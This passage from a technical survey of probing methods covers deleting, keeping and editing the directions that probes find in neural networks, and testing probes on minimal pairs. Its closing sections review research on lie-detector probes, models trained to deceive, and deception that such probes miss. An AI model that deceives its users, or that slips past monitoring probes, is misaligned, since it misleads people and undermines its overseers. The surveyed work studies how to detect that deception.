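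Dyck is a better test of whether the model uses the property because the directions were removed at earlier layers. But 100 directions are most of a 128-dimensional representation, and removing that many at random was also destructive. The comparison is clearer at 32 directions, where the transformer lost 83% when the probe's directions were removed and 4% when random ones were. The LSTM lost 57% and 28%, which is much less conclusive.

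Removal was harder in larger, pretrained models, whose representations had 768 numbers. Even with up to 256 directions deleted, the refitted probe fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs. On Parity, Pythia-160M lost 71% of its task accuracy and Mamba-130M lost 89%, compared with 2.4% and 1.3% when random subspaces were deleted, but the results varied widely between runs. *Refit the Probe* treats these losses as lower bounds on the loss that complete removal would cause. They are lower bounds only if the deleted directions carried nothing else the task required, which the experiments on BERT give reason to doubt.

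The paper also identifies three ways in which a test can go wrong before any question of redundancy comes up:

- The probe and the deletion may act on different vectors. Mamba's code returns a layer's new output separately from the running total it will join, and a researcher can easily read one and edit the other.
- The probe's direction may carry very little variance. This happened with the pretrained Mamba on Parity, where deleting the direction cost 0.02%.
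- Several layers may tie for the best probe accuracy. In the small Mamba networks on Dyck, the tie fell on the third layer in some runs and the fourth in others, and deletion cost 12% to 14% at one and nothing at the other.

Deletion may do the most damage at a different layer from the one where the probe is most accurate. In Mamba-130M on Dyck, probe accuracy peaked at 99.0% in the last layer, where deleting the probe's direction reduced task accuracy by 0.67%. Deletion four layers earlier reduced it by 46.3%.

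### Keeping only the property

*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) tested amnesic probing on a task where known properties determine the answer. A model reads two sentences that differ in one noun phrase and decides whether the first implies the second. "I ate an apple" implies "I ate fruit", but "I did not eat an apple" does not imply "I did not eat fruit". The answer depends on how the two phrases relate in meaning and on whether the surrounding sentence preserves or reverses that relation.

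Removing these properties barely changed the accuracy of a RoBERTa model that was right 79.79% of the time, although it should have ruined the model's answers. Removing the relation between the phrases changed accuracy by 0.06 points, removing the effect of the surrounding sentence changed it by −0.09, and removing the combination of the two changed it by 0.32. Rozanova and colleagues then removed the correct answer itself. A linear probe's accuracy on the answer fell from 78.05% to 40.56%, but the model's accuracy fell by only 1.57 points.

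They attribute this to redundancy and to how few directions INLP removed from a large representation. They also dismiss nonlinear encodings as an explanation, on the grounds that the model's final classifier is linear. But if a linear classifier is still right 78% of the time, INLP must have missed information that a linear rule can use. RoBERTa's standard classification head, however, has a nonlinear hidden layer, so it could recover the answer as the multi-layer probe recovered gender from stripped word vectors.

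Their alternative, mnestic probing, keeps only the directions that INLP found, replacing x with x − Px, where P is INLP's final projection. A researcher can add the directions back one round at a time and measure how the model's accuracy recovers. When Rozanova and colleagues kept directions for the correct answer, or for the two properties combined, accuracy rose much faster than with random directions. It rose nearly as fast with directions for the relation between the phrases. With directions for the effect of the surrounding sentence, accuracy did not rise clearly faster than with random ones, so the test gives little evidence that the model relies on those directions.

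Removal tests whether the network can do without certain directions, while mnestic probing tests whether keeping only those directions is enough. A redundant property can pass the mnestic test even when removing one copy has no effect. However, keeping enough directions restores any representation, so the only informative result is how quickly accuracy recovers compared with keeping random directions. A single random draw is an unreliable comparison, because in some draws as few as three random directions matched the full model's accuracy, while in others accuracy was far lower. Keeping the chosen directions may also preserve correlated properties.

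## Altering the property and watching the model's output

Altering a property lets researchers predict a particular change in the output, which removing it does not. They take an input whose correct output depends on the property, edit the representation until a probe predicts a different value for the property, and run the remaining layers on the edited representation. If the network uses the information the probe detects, its output should change to fit the new value.

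Tucker and colleagues describe the test in terms of the features that the probe uses and the features that the later layers use. The edit is based on the probe, so it always changes the probe's features, but it can affect the output only by changing features that the later layers use. If the output changes as predicted, that is evidence that the two sets overlap.

The test can use expressive probes because it checks whether the edit changes the model's output. If a multi-layer probe parses sentences by itself, using features that the later layers ignore, the edit will change the probe's answer but not the model's output.

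A successful test doesn't show that the layer itself stores the property, because later layers may compute it. In the toy example, following the multi-layer probe's gradient lowered a and b from 1 to 0.4 and reversed the probe's answer. Suppose the layer stores a and b but not their product. If the later layers compute the product by the probe's formula, |a + b| − 1, their answer also reverses. If they multiply a by b instead, they get 0.16, which is still positive, so the output stays the same even though they use the numbers that the edit changed.

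### Following the probe's gradient

The 2021 algorithm of Tucker and colleagues works on sentences with two possible structures, or parses:

1. Run the sentence through the first k layers and store the representations z.
2. Choose one parse, s′, and work out what the probe should output for it.
3. Start with z′ = z and compute the probe's loss, L(p(z′), s′), where p is the probe.
4. Replace z′ with z′ − δ∇L, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to z′ and δ is a small step. The weights of the probe and the network stay fixed.
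5. Repeat until the loss has failed to improve for 5,000 updates in a row.
6. Pass z′ through the layers after k and record the output.
7. Start again from z with the other parse.

In practice, the step comes from Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001. Adam is a standard optimiser that adjusts the step size automatically. Stopping after as few as 50 updates without improvement gave similar results.

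The last step is a control. Both edits disturb the representation in the same way, so general damage should affect both outputs alike. If the two outputs move apart in the directions the grammar predicts, damage is an unlikely explanation.

### Sentences with two parses

A parse tree links each word to the word it depends on. Of the four types of probe that Tucker and colleagues used, the depth probe predicts how many links separate each word from the top of the tree, and the distance probe predicts how many separate each pair of words. Both are linear. The remaining two are nonlinear distance probes with two and three layers. The researchers trained all four on every layer of two large BERT models, one that predicts missing words and one fine-tuned to answer questions by picking out a span of text. They tested two kinds of ambiguity on each model:

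| Model | Example | Sentences | What the parse should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall. | 243 | "was" or "were" |
| Word prediction | When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran. | 60 | an adverb or a noun such as "she" |
| Question answering | The rich men and tall women who were corrupt paid the judge. Who was corrupt? | 192 | both groups or only the women |
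| Question answering | The woman saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope? | 144 | the woman or the boy |

All the probes predicted syntax well on both models, but their edits had different effects. In the word-prediction model, edits with distance probes changed the output in the grammatically expected direction, and the multi-layer probes worked better than the linear one. With the three-layer probe, editing towards the plural parse made plural verbs significantly more likely at several layers, including 6 to 14. At layers 4 to 21, it also raised their probability more than the singular edit did. On the second set of sentences, the adverb edit favoured adverbs across a similar range of layers. Edits with the depth probe had no consistent effect.

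In the question-answering model, no probe produced a consistent effect. The answer depended more on the layer where the researchers inserted the edit than on the parse they had chosen. They concluded that the word-prediction model uses something like distances in the parse tree. They also concluded that the question-answering model may not use syntax, but conceded that the failed edits couldn't prove this.

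The positive result is convincing for these constructions because it appeared in two of them and across many adjacent layers. But it is narrower than one might expect from the number of sentences, since all 243 coordination sentences come from one template with five slots and three possible words for each, and so differ only in vocabulary.

### Dropout probes

Both negative conclusions were premature. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) argued in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* that an edit can fail because the network stores syntactic information redundantly and later layers use a copy that the probe does not use.

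To address this, the researchers put a dropout layer in front of the probe. During training, the layer set a random selection of the representation's entries to zero, with a new selection for each batch. They turned dropout off when computing the edit.

A simple example shows why dropout helps. Suppose the representation is (y, y) and a linear probe predicts w₁y + w₂y. Any two weights that add up to 1 predict y perfectly, so training may put all the weight on one copy. If dropout deletes each copy independently with probability α, the average prediction depends only on the sum of the weights, but the variance is α(1 − α)(w₁² + w₂²)y². For a given sum, this is smallest when w₁ = w₂, so training spreads the weight over both copies, and the gradient then changes both.

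To test for redundancy, Tucker and colleagues estimated how much information the fourth layer's representations carry about each word's depth in the parse tree. In the word-prediction model, the first half of the representation carried 2.2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the second half 2.6, and the whole 2.7. If the halves carried separate information, the whole would carry at least 4.8. The estimates are lower bounds, so the whole might carry more than 2.7 nats, but 4.8 would need over 120 equally common depths, more than sentences have in practice, so the two halves must carry some of the same information.

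The new experiments used the smaller BERT-base and only three-layer probes. As before, edits made with standard distance probes affected the word-prediction model's output, while edits made with standard depth probes had little or no effect. When dropout masked 40% of the entries, edits made with either type of probe had much larger effects. The earlier finding that BERT uses distance and not depth was therefore at least partly an artefact of the depth probe.

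The question-answering model now responded as well, most strongly on sentences like "I saw the men and the women were tall." Dropout was not the only cause, because distance probes had a small effect even without it. That effect was smaller when the researchers trained the probes for 30 passes through the data, as in 2021, instead of up to 100.

Adding dropout made the probes less accurate at parsing, but their edits affected the output more. Accuracy is therefore a poor basis for choosing which probe to edit with. Dropout may also cause edits to change correlated properties, because a probe that learns to use every informative entry will use some that carry only those properties.

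Two models trained to judge whether one sentence implies another still barely responded, with no edit to the ambiguous sentences shifting more than 1% of the probability. One had received extra training on syntactically tricky examples and scored 99% on a separate test of such examples, so supplying the correct parse could hardly have improved its score. The other scored 50% on that test because it always answered that the implication held. Supplying the correct parse made no significant difference to its score either, although it had plenty of room to improve.

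Supplying the correct parse helped the question-answering model on 288 difficult prompts, such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?" This is the kind of evidence that Harding's misrepresentation criterion requires.

Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues had similar success outside language in *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* (2022). They edited an image classifier's representations to encode whether each picture showed an animal or a vehicle. Accuracy at naming the object rose from about 51% to 53% with an ordinary linear probe and to 54% with dropout. For simulated cars at a junction, dropout rates from 0 to 0.8 made no significant difference, so redundancy may matter less in some networks. The paper's printed update formula adds the gradient, which would raise the probe's loss, so implementations should subtract it instead.

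### Reflecting the representation

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, replaced the gradient search with a formula. Their method, AlterRep, uses the directions that INLP finds but reverses the representation along them instead of deleting them:

1. Run INLP for m rounds to get m directions w₁, …, wₘ, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Each comes from a linear probe for the property.
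2. Split the representation h into its components along these directions, (wᵢ·h)wᵢ, and the remainder h_N, which none of the m probes can read.
3. Choose a step size α and compute one counterfactual for each value of the property:

h⁺ = h_N + α Σ |wᵢ·h| wᵢ

h⁻ = h_N − α Σ |wᵢ·h| wᵢ

4. Insert each counterfactual at the chosen layer and run the remaining layers.

The original formula uses sign functions instead of absolute values but gives the same results. Because the directions are at right angles, wᵢ·h⁻ = −α|wᵢ·h|. Every probe therefore assigns h⁻ to the negative class, and likewise h⁺ to the positive class, unless the component of h along that probe's direction is zero.

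With α = 1, a component on the wrong side of a probe's boundary moves to its mirror image, and a component already on the right side stays where it is. Larger values of α exaggerate the property. For example, if wᵢ·h = 0.5, the component in h⁻ is −0.5 with α = 1 and −2 with α = 4, the value Ravfogel and colleagues used. The size of the edit also depends on the component's original size. With α = 4, a component of 0.01 becomes only −0.04, so a representation close to the boundary hardly moves.

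The gradient method can use a nonlinear probe and change each representation along a different path. AlterRep can only change representations along directions that linear probes find, but it leaves the components orthogonal to those directions unchanged, and its single setting has a clear geometric meaning.

### Relative clauses and verb agreement

In "The skater the officers love ___ happy," the missing verb must agree with "skater," because the blank comes after the relative clause "the officers love." If BERT uses the clause's boundary to choose the verb, then altering its representation to encode the blank as inside the clause should make the incorrect "are" more likely. Altering it to encode the blank more strongly as outside the clause should make errors rarer.

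Ravfogel and colleagues took care to find directions for the boundary and nothing else. They trained the probes on sentences in the past tense, where most English verbs have the same form in the singular and the plural, so the directions were unlikely to carry number. Many of the same words appeared inside relative clauses in some training sentences and outside them in others. They used eight directions and measured the probability of the wrong verb as a share of the combined probability of "is" and "are." On BERT-base, this averaged 8% before any edit. The largest changes were as follows:

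| Test sentences | Edit | Change in error probability |
|---|---|---|
| Skater and officers differ in number | Blank encoded as inside the clause | +14 points (layer 7) |
| The same | Blank encoded as outside the clause | −2 points (layer 6) |
| Only those BERT originally got wrong | Blank encoded as outside the clause | −16 points (layer 6) |
| Both nouns have the same number, or there is no relative clause | Either | No significant change |

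The 2-point fall was within the margin of error, but BERT had little room to improve. The 16-point fall was larger partly because the researchers chose sentences that BERT had gotten wrong. Any edit that brought the two verbs closer in probability would lower the error on those sentences. However, the edit reversed BERT's preference in up to 30% of them, which just bringing the probabilities closer would not reliably do.

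Ten random sets of eight directions produced only very small changes, and these did not follow the predicted pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly, so BERT seems to encode the boundary partly in a form they all share. Other step sizes gave similar results, but at α = 8, and to a lesser extent at α = 6, errors also rose in the control sentences, a sign that the edit had begun to do general damage.

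A probe could tell words inside a clause from words outside it with over 90% accuracy at every layer above the embeddings, but edits had the predicted effect only at layers 5 to 8 of 12. Ravfogel and colleagues infer that the other layers hold boundary information that does not affect the output. Another explanation is possible because they edited only the blank's representation, one layer at a time. After an early edit, later layers could recover the boundary information from the other words, and by the last layers BERT may already have computed its verb prediction.

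### Edited game boards

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested alteration on a problem where every prediction can be checked exactly. They trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, on the moves of 20 million random but legal games, without giving it the board or the rules. Its top-ranked next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained network.

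The probes classified each square as black, white or empty. These are the lowest error rates at any layer:

| Network | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Adding a second layer to the probe barely helped on the untrained network, so the probe could not compute the board from whatever record of the moves random weights preserve. This is evidence against the probe recomputing the board from the moves in the trained network, but it doesn't rule that out, because training might have put the same record into a form that is easier to use.

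To test whether the model uses its representation of the board, Li and colleagues changed the contents of a single square. They followed the two-layer probe's gradient to edit the representation of the latest move, starting at the fourth layer. They had to repeat the edit at every later layer because those layers still receive information about the old board. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the square's original colour. In a later paper on world models, Li and colleagues explain that a transformer's layers all read from and write to the same running total, so changing what that total encodes may require edits at several layers.

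If N moves are legal on the edited board, the network's N most probable moves should be those moves. Li and colleagues counted both the illegal moves in this list and the legal moves missing from it. The average was 0.12 errors per board across 1,000 positions that can occur in a real game, and 0.06 across 1,000 that no legal sequence of moves can reach. Without the edit, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors against the same edited boards. Each illegal move in the list displaces a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means that an average of 0.12 is about six wrong moves per hundred boards. The result on the unreachable boards is more impressive because they cannot have appeared in the network's training data.

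Li and colleagues concluded that the network uses its representation of the board and that this representation is nonlinear. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) supported only the first conclusion. Its linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy when classifying squares as "mine," "yours" or "empty," compared with about 75% when using black and white. Adding the probe's direction to the representation at every layer was enough to change a piece's owner, and the network then averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. When a piece was erased instead, the average was 0.02 errors.

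The two-layer probe worked for editing because, in any one position, changing a piece's colour is the same as changing its owner. A successful edit with an expressive probe can therefore show what information the network uses while giving a misleading picture of how the network encodes it.

A successful edit also doesn't show that the network has no other route to the answer. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the network often arrived at the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board correctly. Edits to the board still changed its late-game predictions, with 0.11 errors against 1.99. The researchers suggest that the network has several mechanisms, including simpler ones for positions where most squares are full.

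### Tests on newer language models

BERT dates from 2018 and Othello-GPT is a small network that plays one game, so these results may not hold for current language models. Newer tests mostly use steering, which adds a fixed direction to the model's representations while it generates text. These tests still use open models of moderate size, which are much less capable than the strongest systems.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, asked whether the direction that best detects a property is also the best one for changing it. They tested truthfulness and sentiment on LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using the family of directions

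w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ,

where δ is the difference between the average representations of the two classes, Σ is the covariance within the classes, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, w is close to the best linear probe. As λ grows, w approaches δ itself. To compare directions fairly, they chose the strength of each edit so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

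In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and property, the direction that worked best for steering was closer to δ than the best probe was. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had a 27% to 56% stronger effect than δ, but this advantage shrank or vanished when the probe and the steering test used matching texts.

In the earlier example with singular and plural nouns, the best probe pointed along (4, 1), but turning an average singular noun into an average plural one means adding (2, 2). An edit along the probe's direction that changes its score by the same amount adds about (2.35, 0.59). Later layers that rely on the second coordinate would then receive less than a third of the change needed. AlterRep also moves representations along probes' weight directions, so its edits can have the same problem.

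Properties differ in how well their directions control the output. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that adding one direction reliably changed the output language across several model families, although the best layer varied. Removing the direction did not completely erase the language's identity, which suggests that the models also encode it elsewhere.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a model trained by reward that never gave a truthful answer in trials involving a rival, although a linear probe could still recover the truth perfectly. Adding the probe's direction at four small doses, the largest 8.6% of the typical length of a representation, produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials per condition. Any effect on the answers at those doses was therefore tiny at most. The model's confidence might have shifted without changing any answer, and the result doesn't show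 what larger doses would do.

An edit can also change the output in the wrong way. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction to steer a model towards correct answers, including a probe's weights, its gradient and the difference between class averages. The procedure itself worked, in that steering at zero strength reproduced the normal output exactly and the effect grew with the strength, but the outputs did not change as intended. The evaluations were small, so they give only weak evidence about any one method.

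Some researchers now choose what to edit by its effect on the output. *COMPASS* (2026) notes that every attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) has different average activations for correct and incorrect answers, whether or not it affects the output. Choosing heads by how well a probe can decode correctness may therefore pick some that have no effect or the opposite of the intended one. Editing heads chosen by how they shift the model's scores for the next token improved accuracy on short-answer mathematics in three open models.

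Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, reached a similar conclusion about a truth probe. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a representation as a combination of a few features. They found that the features best aligned with the probe's weights are not necessarily the ones the model uses. They identified many more of the features that affected behaviour when they took into account how active each feature was.

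Khorasani and colleagues' probe-free edits changed the target property more reliably than probe-based edits on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The method also had to lower the score of "is", because an edit chosen only to raise "are" might raise "is" even more. All these methods choose edits by their effect on the output, so they are better suited to controlling a model than to testing a probe.

### The four outcomes

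Combining probe accuracy with the effect of the edit gives four possible results, none of which has only one explanation:

| Probe accuracy | Output follows the edit? | Usual interpretation | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | The network uses the property in the form the probe reads | The edit changed a correlated property; the later layers compute the property from the same features |
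| High | No | The network encodes the property without using it, or the probe recomputes it | The network uses another copy; the edit was too small or covered too few layers; the output had no room to change |
| Low | Yes | The probe found a useful direction but reads it poorly | The edit changed a correlated property or pushed the output directly |
| Low | No | The property is absent or unused at this layer | The probe is too simple or has too little data; the labels do not match the network's own categories |

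Once the probe is accurate and the output responds to edits, the main task is to rule out correlated properties as the cause of the change. This requires some inputs on which the property and its likely correlates predict different outputs, and others on which the property should make no difference. The relative-clause experiment had both. If editing the clause boundary had actually changed how the model encoded the subject's grammatical number, the edit should also have caused errors in sentences with no relative clause.

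Results are hardest to interpret when a probe is accurate but editing the representation with it does not change the output, as the reversal on the question-answering model showed. Before concluding that the network does not use the property, a researcher should try a dropout probe, larger steps and edits at several layers. Finding another edit at the same place that does change the output also helps. For example, the researcher could insert the representation from a real sentence in which the property has the other value. If that has no effect either, the researcher can learn little about the probe from the failure of its edit.

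A direction may classify a property poorly, because other information also varies along it, and still be the one that later layers use. Edits along it can then change the output despite the low accuracy. The same result can arise when an edit simply favours the desired words. Measuring other outputs that depend on the property helps to distinguish the two cases. For example, an edit that actually makes a subject plural should change a later "itself" to "themselves" as well as changing the verb.

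When both the accuracy and the effect are low, the model may still represent the property in a form that the probe's labels don't capture. In Othello-GPT, linear probes for black and white reached only about 75% accuracy, although a linear probe with different labels could recover the whole board.

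## Editing the input and encoding it again

A researcher can also edit the text instead of the activations. They write a second input that differs from the first in the property being studied and in as little else as possible, then run the network on both. The second representation serves as the counterfactual for the first, and the two inputs form a minimal pair.

The network itself produces the representations of both the original and the edited text, but an edit can change more than the intended property. For example, rewriting a casual request as an exam question also changes its length, layout and tone, and a probe may respond to any of these.

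### Changing the gender of a noun

Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, edited ordinary Spanish sentences. In Spanish, articles and adjectives agree with their noun, so changing one noun means changing several words. "El programador talentoso escribió el código" (the talented programmer wrote the code) becomes "La programadora talentosa escribió el código" if the programmer is a woman. Their algorithm works from the sentence's parse tree:

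1. Choose a noun and replace it with its form in the other gender or number.
2. Follow the tree from that noun and change the articles, adjectives and verbs that must agree with it.
3. Leave every other word as it was, even if the result is odd.

The algorithm turns a sentence about a woman giving birth to six babies into one about a man doing so. In ordinary text, childbirth is a strong clue that the noun is feminine, but the edited sentence pairs it with a masculine noun. Amini and colleagues changed gender only for people and animals, because a noun like "puente" (bridge) is always masculine. A native speaker checked 100 edited sentences and accepted 73, so some of a probe's errors on edited sentences may come from faulty Spanish.

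Their causal graph starts with the meaning the writer wants to convey. The meaning influences the noun, its gender and the rest of the sentence (the context). Together these determine the words, and the words determine the representation. Gender and context are correlated because the meaning influences both. Editing the gender removes the arrow from meaning to gender and leaves the context unchanged.

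Let r(g, n, z) be the representation when noun n has gender g in context z. The average effect of gender is

ψ = E[r(masculine, n, z) − r(feminine, n, z)],

where the average runs over all the nouns and contexts in the corpus. The paired estimate takes this difference between each sentence and its edited version and averages the results. The correlational estimate just subtracts the average for naturally feminine nouns from the average for naturally masculine ones.

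Suppose, for simplicity, that the representation is a sum of a part due to gender, γ(g), and a part due to context, κ(z). The paired estimate is then γ(masculine) − γ(feminine). The correlational estimate adds E[κ(z) | masculine] − E[κ(z) | feminine], the difference between the average context parts for masculine and feminine nouns.

In a multilingual BERT, the paired estimates from two corpora pointed in similar directions, while the correlational estimates agreed less. Amini and colleagues also tested whether adding the average effect to a representation changes a model's predictions as a real edit does. When they changed a noun's gender and used RoBERTa to predict its article, their measure of divergence between the predictions before and after the edit was 4.85. Adding the correlational estimate reduced it to 1.09, and adding the paired estimate reduced it to 0.67. For grammatical number,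 however, the correlational estimate was slightly better (1.92 against 2.05), so correcting for context does not always help.

The difference was much larger for probes. Frozen probes for gender scored over 90% on the representation of a token that summarises the sentence, but only about 60% when the test set included edited sentences. Probes trained on a mixture of original and edited sentences did considerably better, though still worse than the original probes did on ordinary text. Much of the original probes' accuracy therefore came from clues in the context. Accuracy fell less on the noun's own representation, where the original probes were almost perfect.

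### Scoring pairs

The results of a frozen-probe test on pairs should include accuracy on the original inputs, accuracy on the edited inputs, and pair accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the probe is right about both. For a yes-or-no property, pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the prediction changes in the correct direction.

Suppose that a probe for gender responds to the noun itself in 100 of 1,000 sentences and to the context in the other 900. In ordinary text, the context suggests the right gender nine times out of ten. Editing the noun then gives these invented results:

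| What the probe responds to | Pairs | Originals right | Edited right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The noun's gender | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A context that suits the original gender | 810 | 810 | 0 | 0 |
| A context that suits the other gender | 90 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 910 (91%) | 190 (19%) | 100 (10%) |

An ordinary test set would show only the 91%. The probe is a good one for context, but pooling the original and edited sentences gives 55%, which makes it look like a weak probe for gender.

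If accuracy is p on the originals and q on the edited inputs, pair accuracy (the share of pairs with both inputs classified correctly) lies between p + q − 1, or zero if that is negative, and the smaller of p and q. With a pooled accuracy of 60%, like the one Amini and colleagues report, pair accuracy could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, so researchers should report both pooled and pair accuracy.

Chance accuracy is also harder to define for pairs, because it depends on how the probe guesses. A probe that always gives the same answer has a pair accuracy of zero, one that guesses independently on each input gets 25%, and one that always gives the two inputs different answers, but in random order, gets 50%.

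A probe can also fail on pairs because its threshold is in the wrong place. If, in every pair, it scores the masculine version higher than the feminine one but both scores are above the threshold, its pair accuracy is zero even though its scores track the property. Comparing the two scores in each pair would reveal this.

### Two states that swap roles

Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, used pairs to test whether a language model represents the options it rejects. Gemma-4-31B read the rules of a small artificial maze and chose between two first moves. Sion then tested whether a probe could use the representation just before the answer to identify a state on the path the model had not chosen.

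The first probe had a pair accuracy of 0.020 on 293 pairs, about what random guessing among six candidates would give (1/36, or 0.028). Sion later found that this probe could not identify labels printed in the prompt, because it represented each candidate by the label's embedding outside any context. Its low accuracy was therefore weak evidence about the model. Replacing those embeddings with the representations the model formed while reading the labels raised pair accuracy to about 0.69 on development data. But only two states could occur at that depth, one on each path, and a control that found the chosen path's state and picked the other one reached 0.818.

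Sion then redesigned the maze so that elimination would not work. The rejected path now forks into one branch that leads to a reward and one that leads to a dead end. In the paired maze, the two branches swap roles, while the model's choice and the list of candidates stay the same. In the main version, the labels come before the first changed line of the prompt, and Sion confirmed that the model's representations of them were bitwise identical in both mazes. A deterministic decoder given only these representations and the model's choice must give the same answer for both mazes. That answer can be right for at most one of them, so the decoder's accuracy cannot exceed 50%.

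The probe's accuracy was 0.521 (p = 0.18), so it did not detect which branch continued. It passed two sensitivity checks, with an accuracy of 0.886 at finding a state on the chosen path among twelve candidates and 0.756 at finding how the chosen path continued. These checks make this null result more informative than the first null result, although another probe or layer might succeed. When the changed lines came before the labels, accuracy was 0.703, but the representations of the labels could then differ between the two mazes.

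Sion originally planned to compare pair accuracy with a chance level of 0.25. In a simulation, a decoder that always gave opposite answers for the two mazes in a pair, but had no information about which answer belonged to which maze, got half the pairs right and passed the test every time. The corrected test compares accuracy on single mazes with 0.5 and treats each family of related mazes as one observation.

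### Negating a statement

Negation is an old way to make pairs for truth probes. Adding "not" reverses a statement's truth and leaves the topic and nearly all the words unchanged. Yetman's example of truth probes that failed on negated statements comes from Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, who used sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges below cover three layers near the end of a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model:

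| Topic | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated, after training on negations from the other topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81.0–82.6% | 37.3–40.8% | 52.6–60.1% |
| Companies | 72.2–76.6% | 43.1–55.5% | 56.7–62.9% |

A probe that ignored "not" would give a statement and its negation the same answer, so its accuracies on the two would add up to about 100%. Its accuracy on the negated facts would then be 17% to 19%. The real probes did better than that, so they did not ignore "not" entirely, but they were still worse than chance on the negated facts. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that merely correlates with truth in the training data.

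Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attributed probes' failures on negated statements to the model rather than the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on plain statements from each of six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, five with Llama-3.1-70B and all six with the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. The trend is plausible, but Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, a low threshold.

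Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the answer also depends on the layer. They trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes were almost perfect on plain statements from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements, their AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was close to 0, which means that they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. We would expect this if the probes detected whether the city and the country belong together. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe generalised well.

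In 2024, Bürger and colleagues explained the failure on negation by proposing two directions, one that tracks truth in general and one that reverses when a statement contains "not". Poulis and colleagues found that the reversing direction explained more of the truth-related variation at layer 7 (about 0.38, against 0.1 for the general direction). The two were equal at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, and the general direction dominated in later layers. The two-direction explanation therefore seems to describe a transition within the network.

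Neither reply fully explains the 2023 result. Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers, where Poulis and colleagues would expect the problem to have disappeared, so the weakness of the older model is the more likely cause. Both replies also measure AUROC on negated statements as a group, which does not compare a statement with its own negation. A probe could rank the negated statements perfectly among themselves and still score all of them below its threshold for "true", a failure that pair accuracy would reveal.

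### Lies under the same prompt

Researchers often collect lies by instructing a model to deceive and honest answers by instructing it to be helpful. A probe can then separate the two by detecting the instruction. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes on 8,916 answers from three models. Each model answered factual questions once as a helpful assistant and once in the role of someone who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In a second version of the test, the true and false answers both followed the same role-play prompt, so a probe could not use the prompt to tell them apart. Many of the probes failed, particularly on this second version.

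This design has a side effect. The model would probably not have written the true answer while playing a flat-earther, so truth now goes with unlikely text and with disobeying the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore built three more datasets, each of which sets truth against one possible confounder:

- Likelihood: earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes the wrong answer more probable than the right one.
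- Persona belief: the prompt describes a character who privately believes something false but may or may not say so.
- Compliance: the prompt asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, and the wrong one, "[11]", follows it.

Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests. A new linear probe, trained on simple facts and on answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three. The same researchers designed the probe and the tests, so the probe may still rely on a confounder they did not consider.

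These results are relevant to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), which found that the choice of system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in how well deception probes performed, while the choice of training data explained 2.5%. The paper infers that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular subject matter. The probes could also be detecting the wording of the instruction. Separating the two explanations requires comparing honest and deceptive answers given under the same prompt.

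*The Truth Was Never Gone* also recommends breaking the link between an answer's meaning and the symbol the model outputs. If "A" always stood for the true option, a probe could succeed by predicting the letter.

Berger's (2026) *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* departs from the usual test by examining deception that involves no false statement. Some of the three open models tested could reliably mislead in this way. A probe that tracked only whether statements were true would miss this kind of deception.

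A probe that passes tests on prompted lies may not work on other kinds of lies. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested detectors of prompted lying on 31 open models and found that they worked better on more capable models. But both activation probes in the study did much worse on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed.

### Tests that look like conversations

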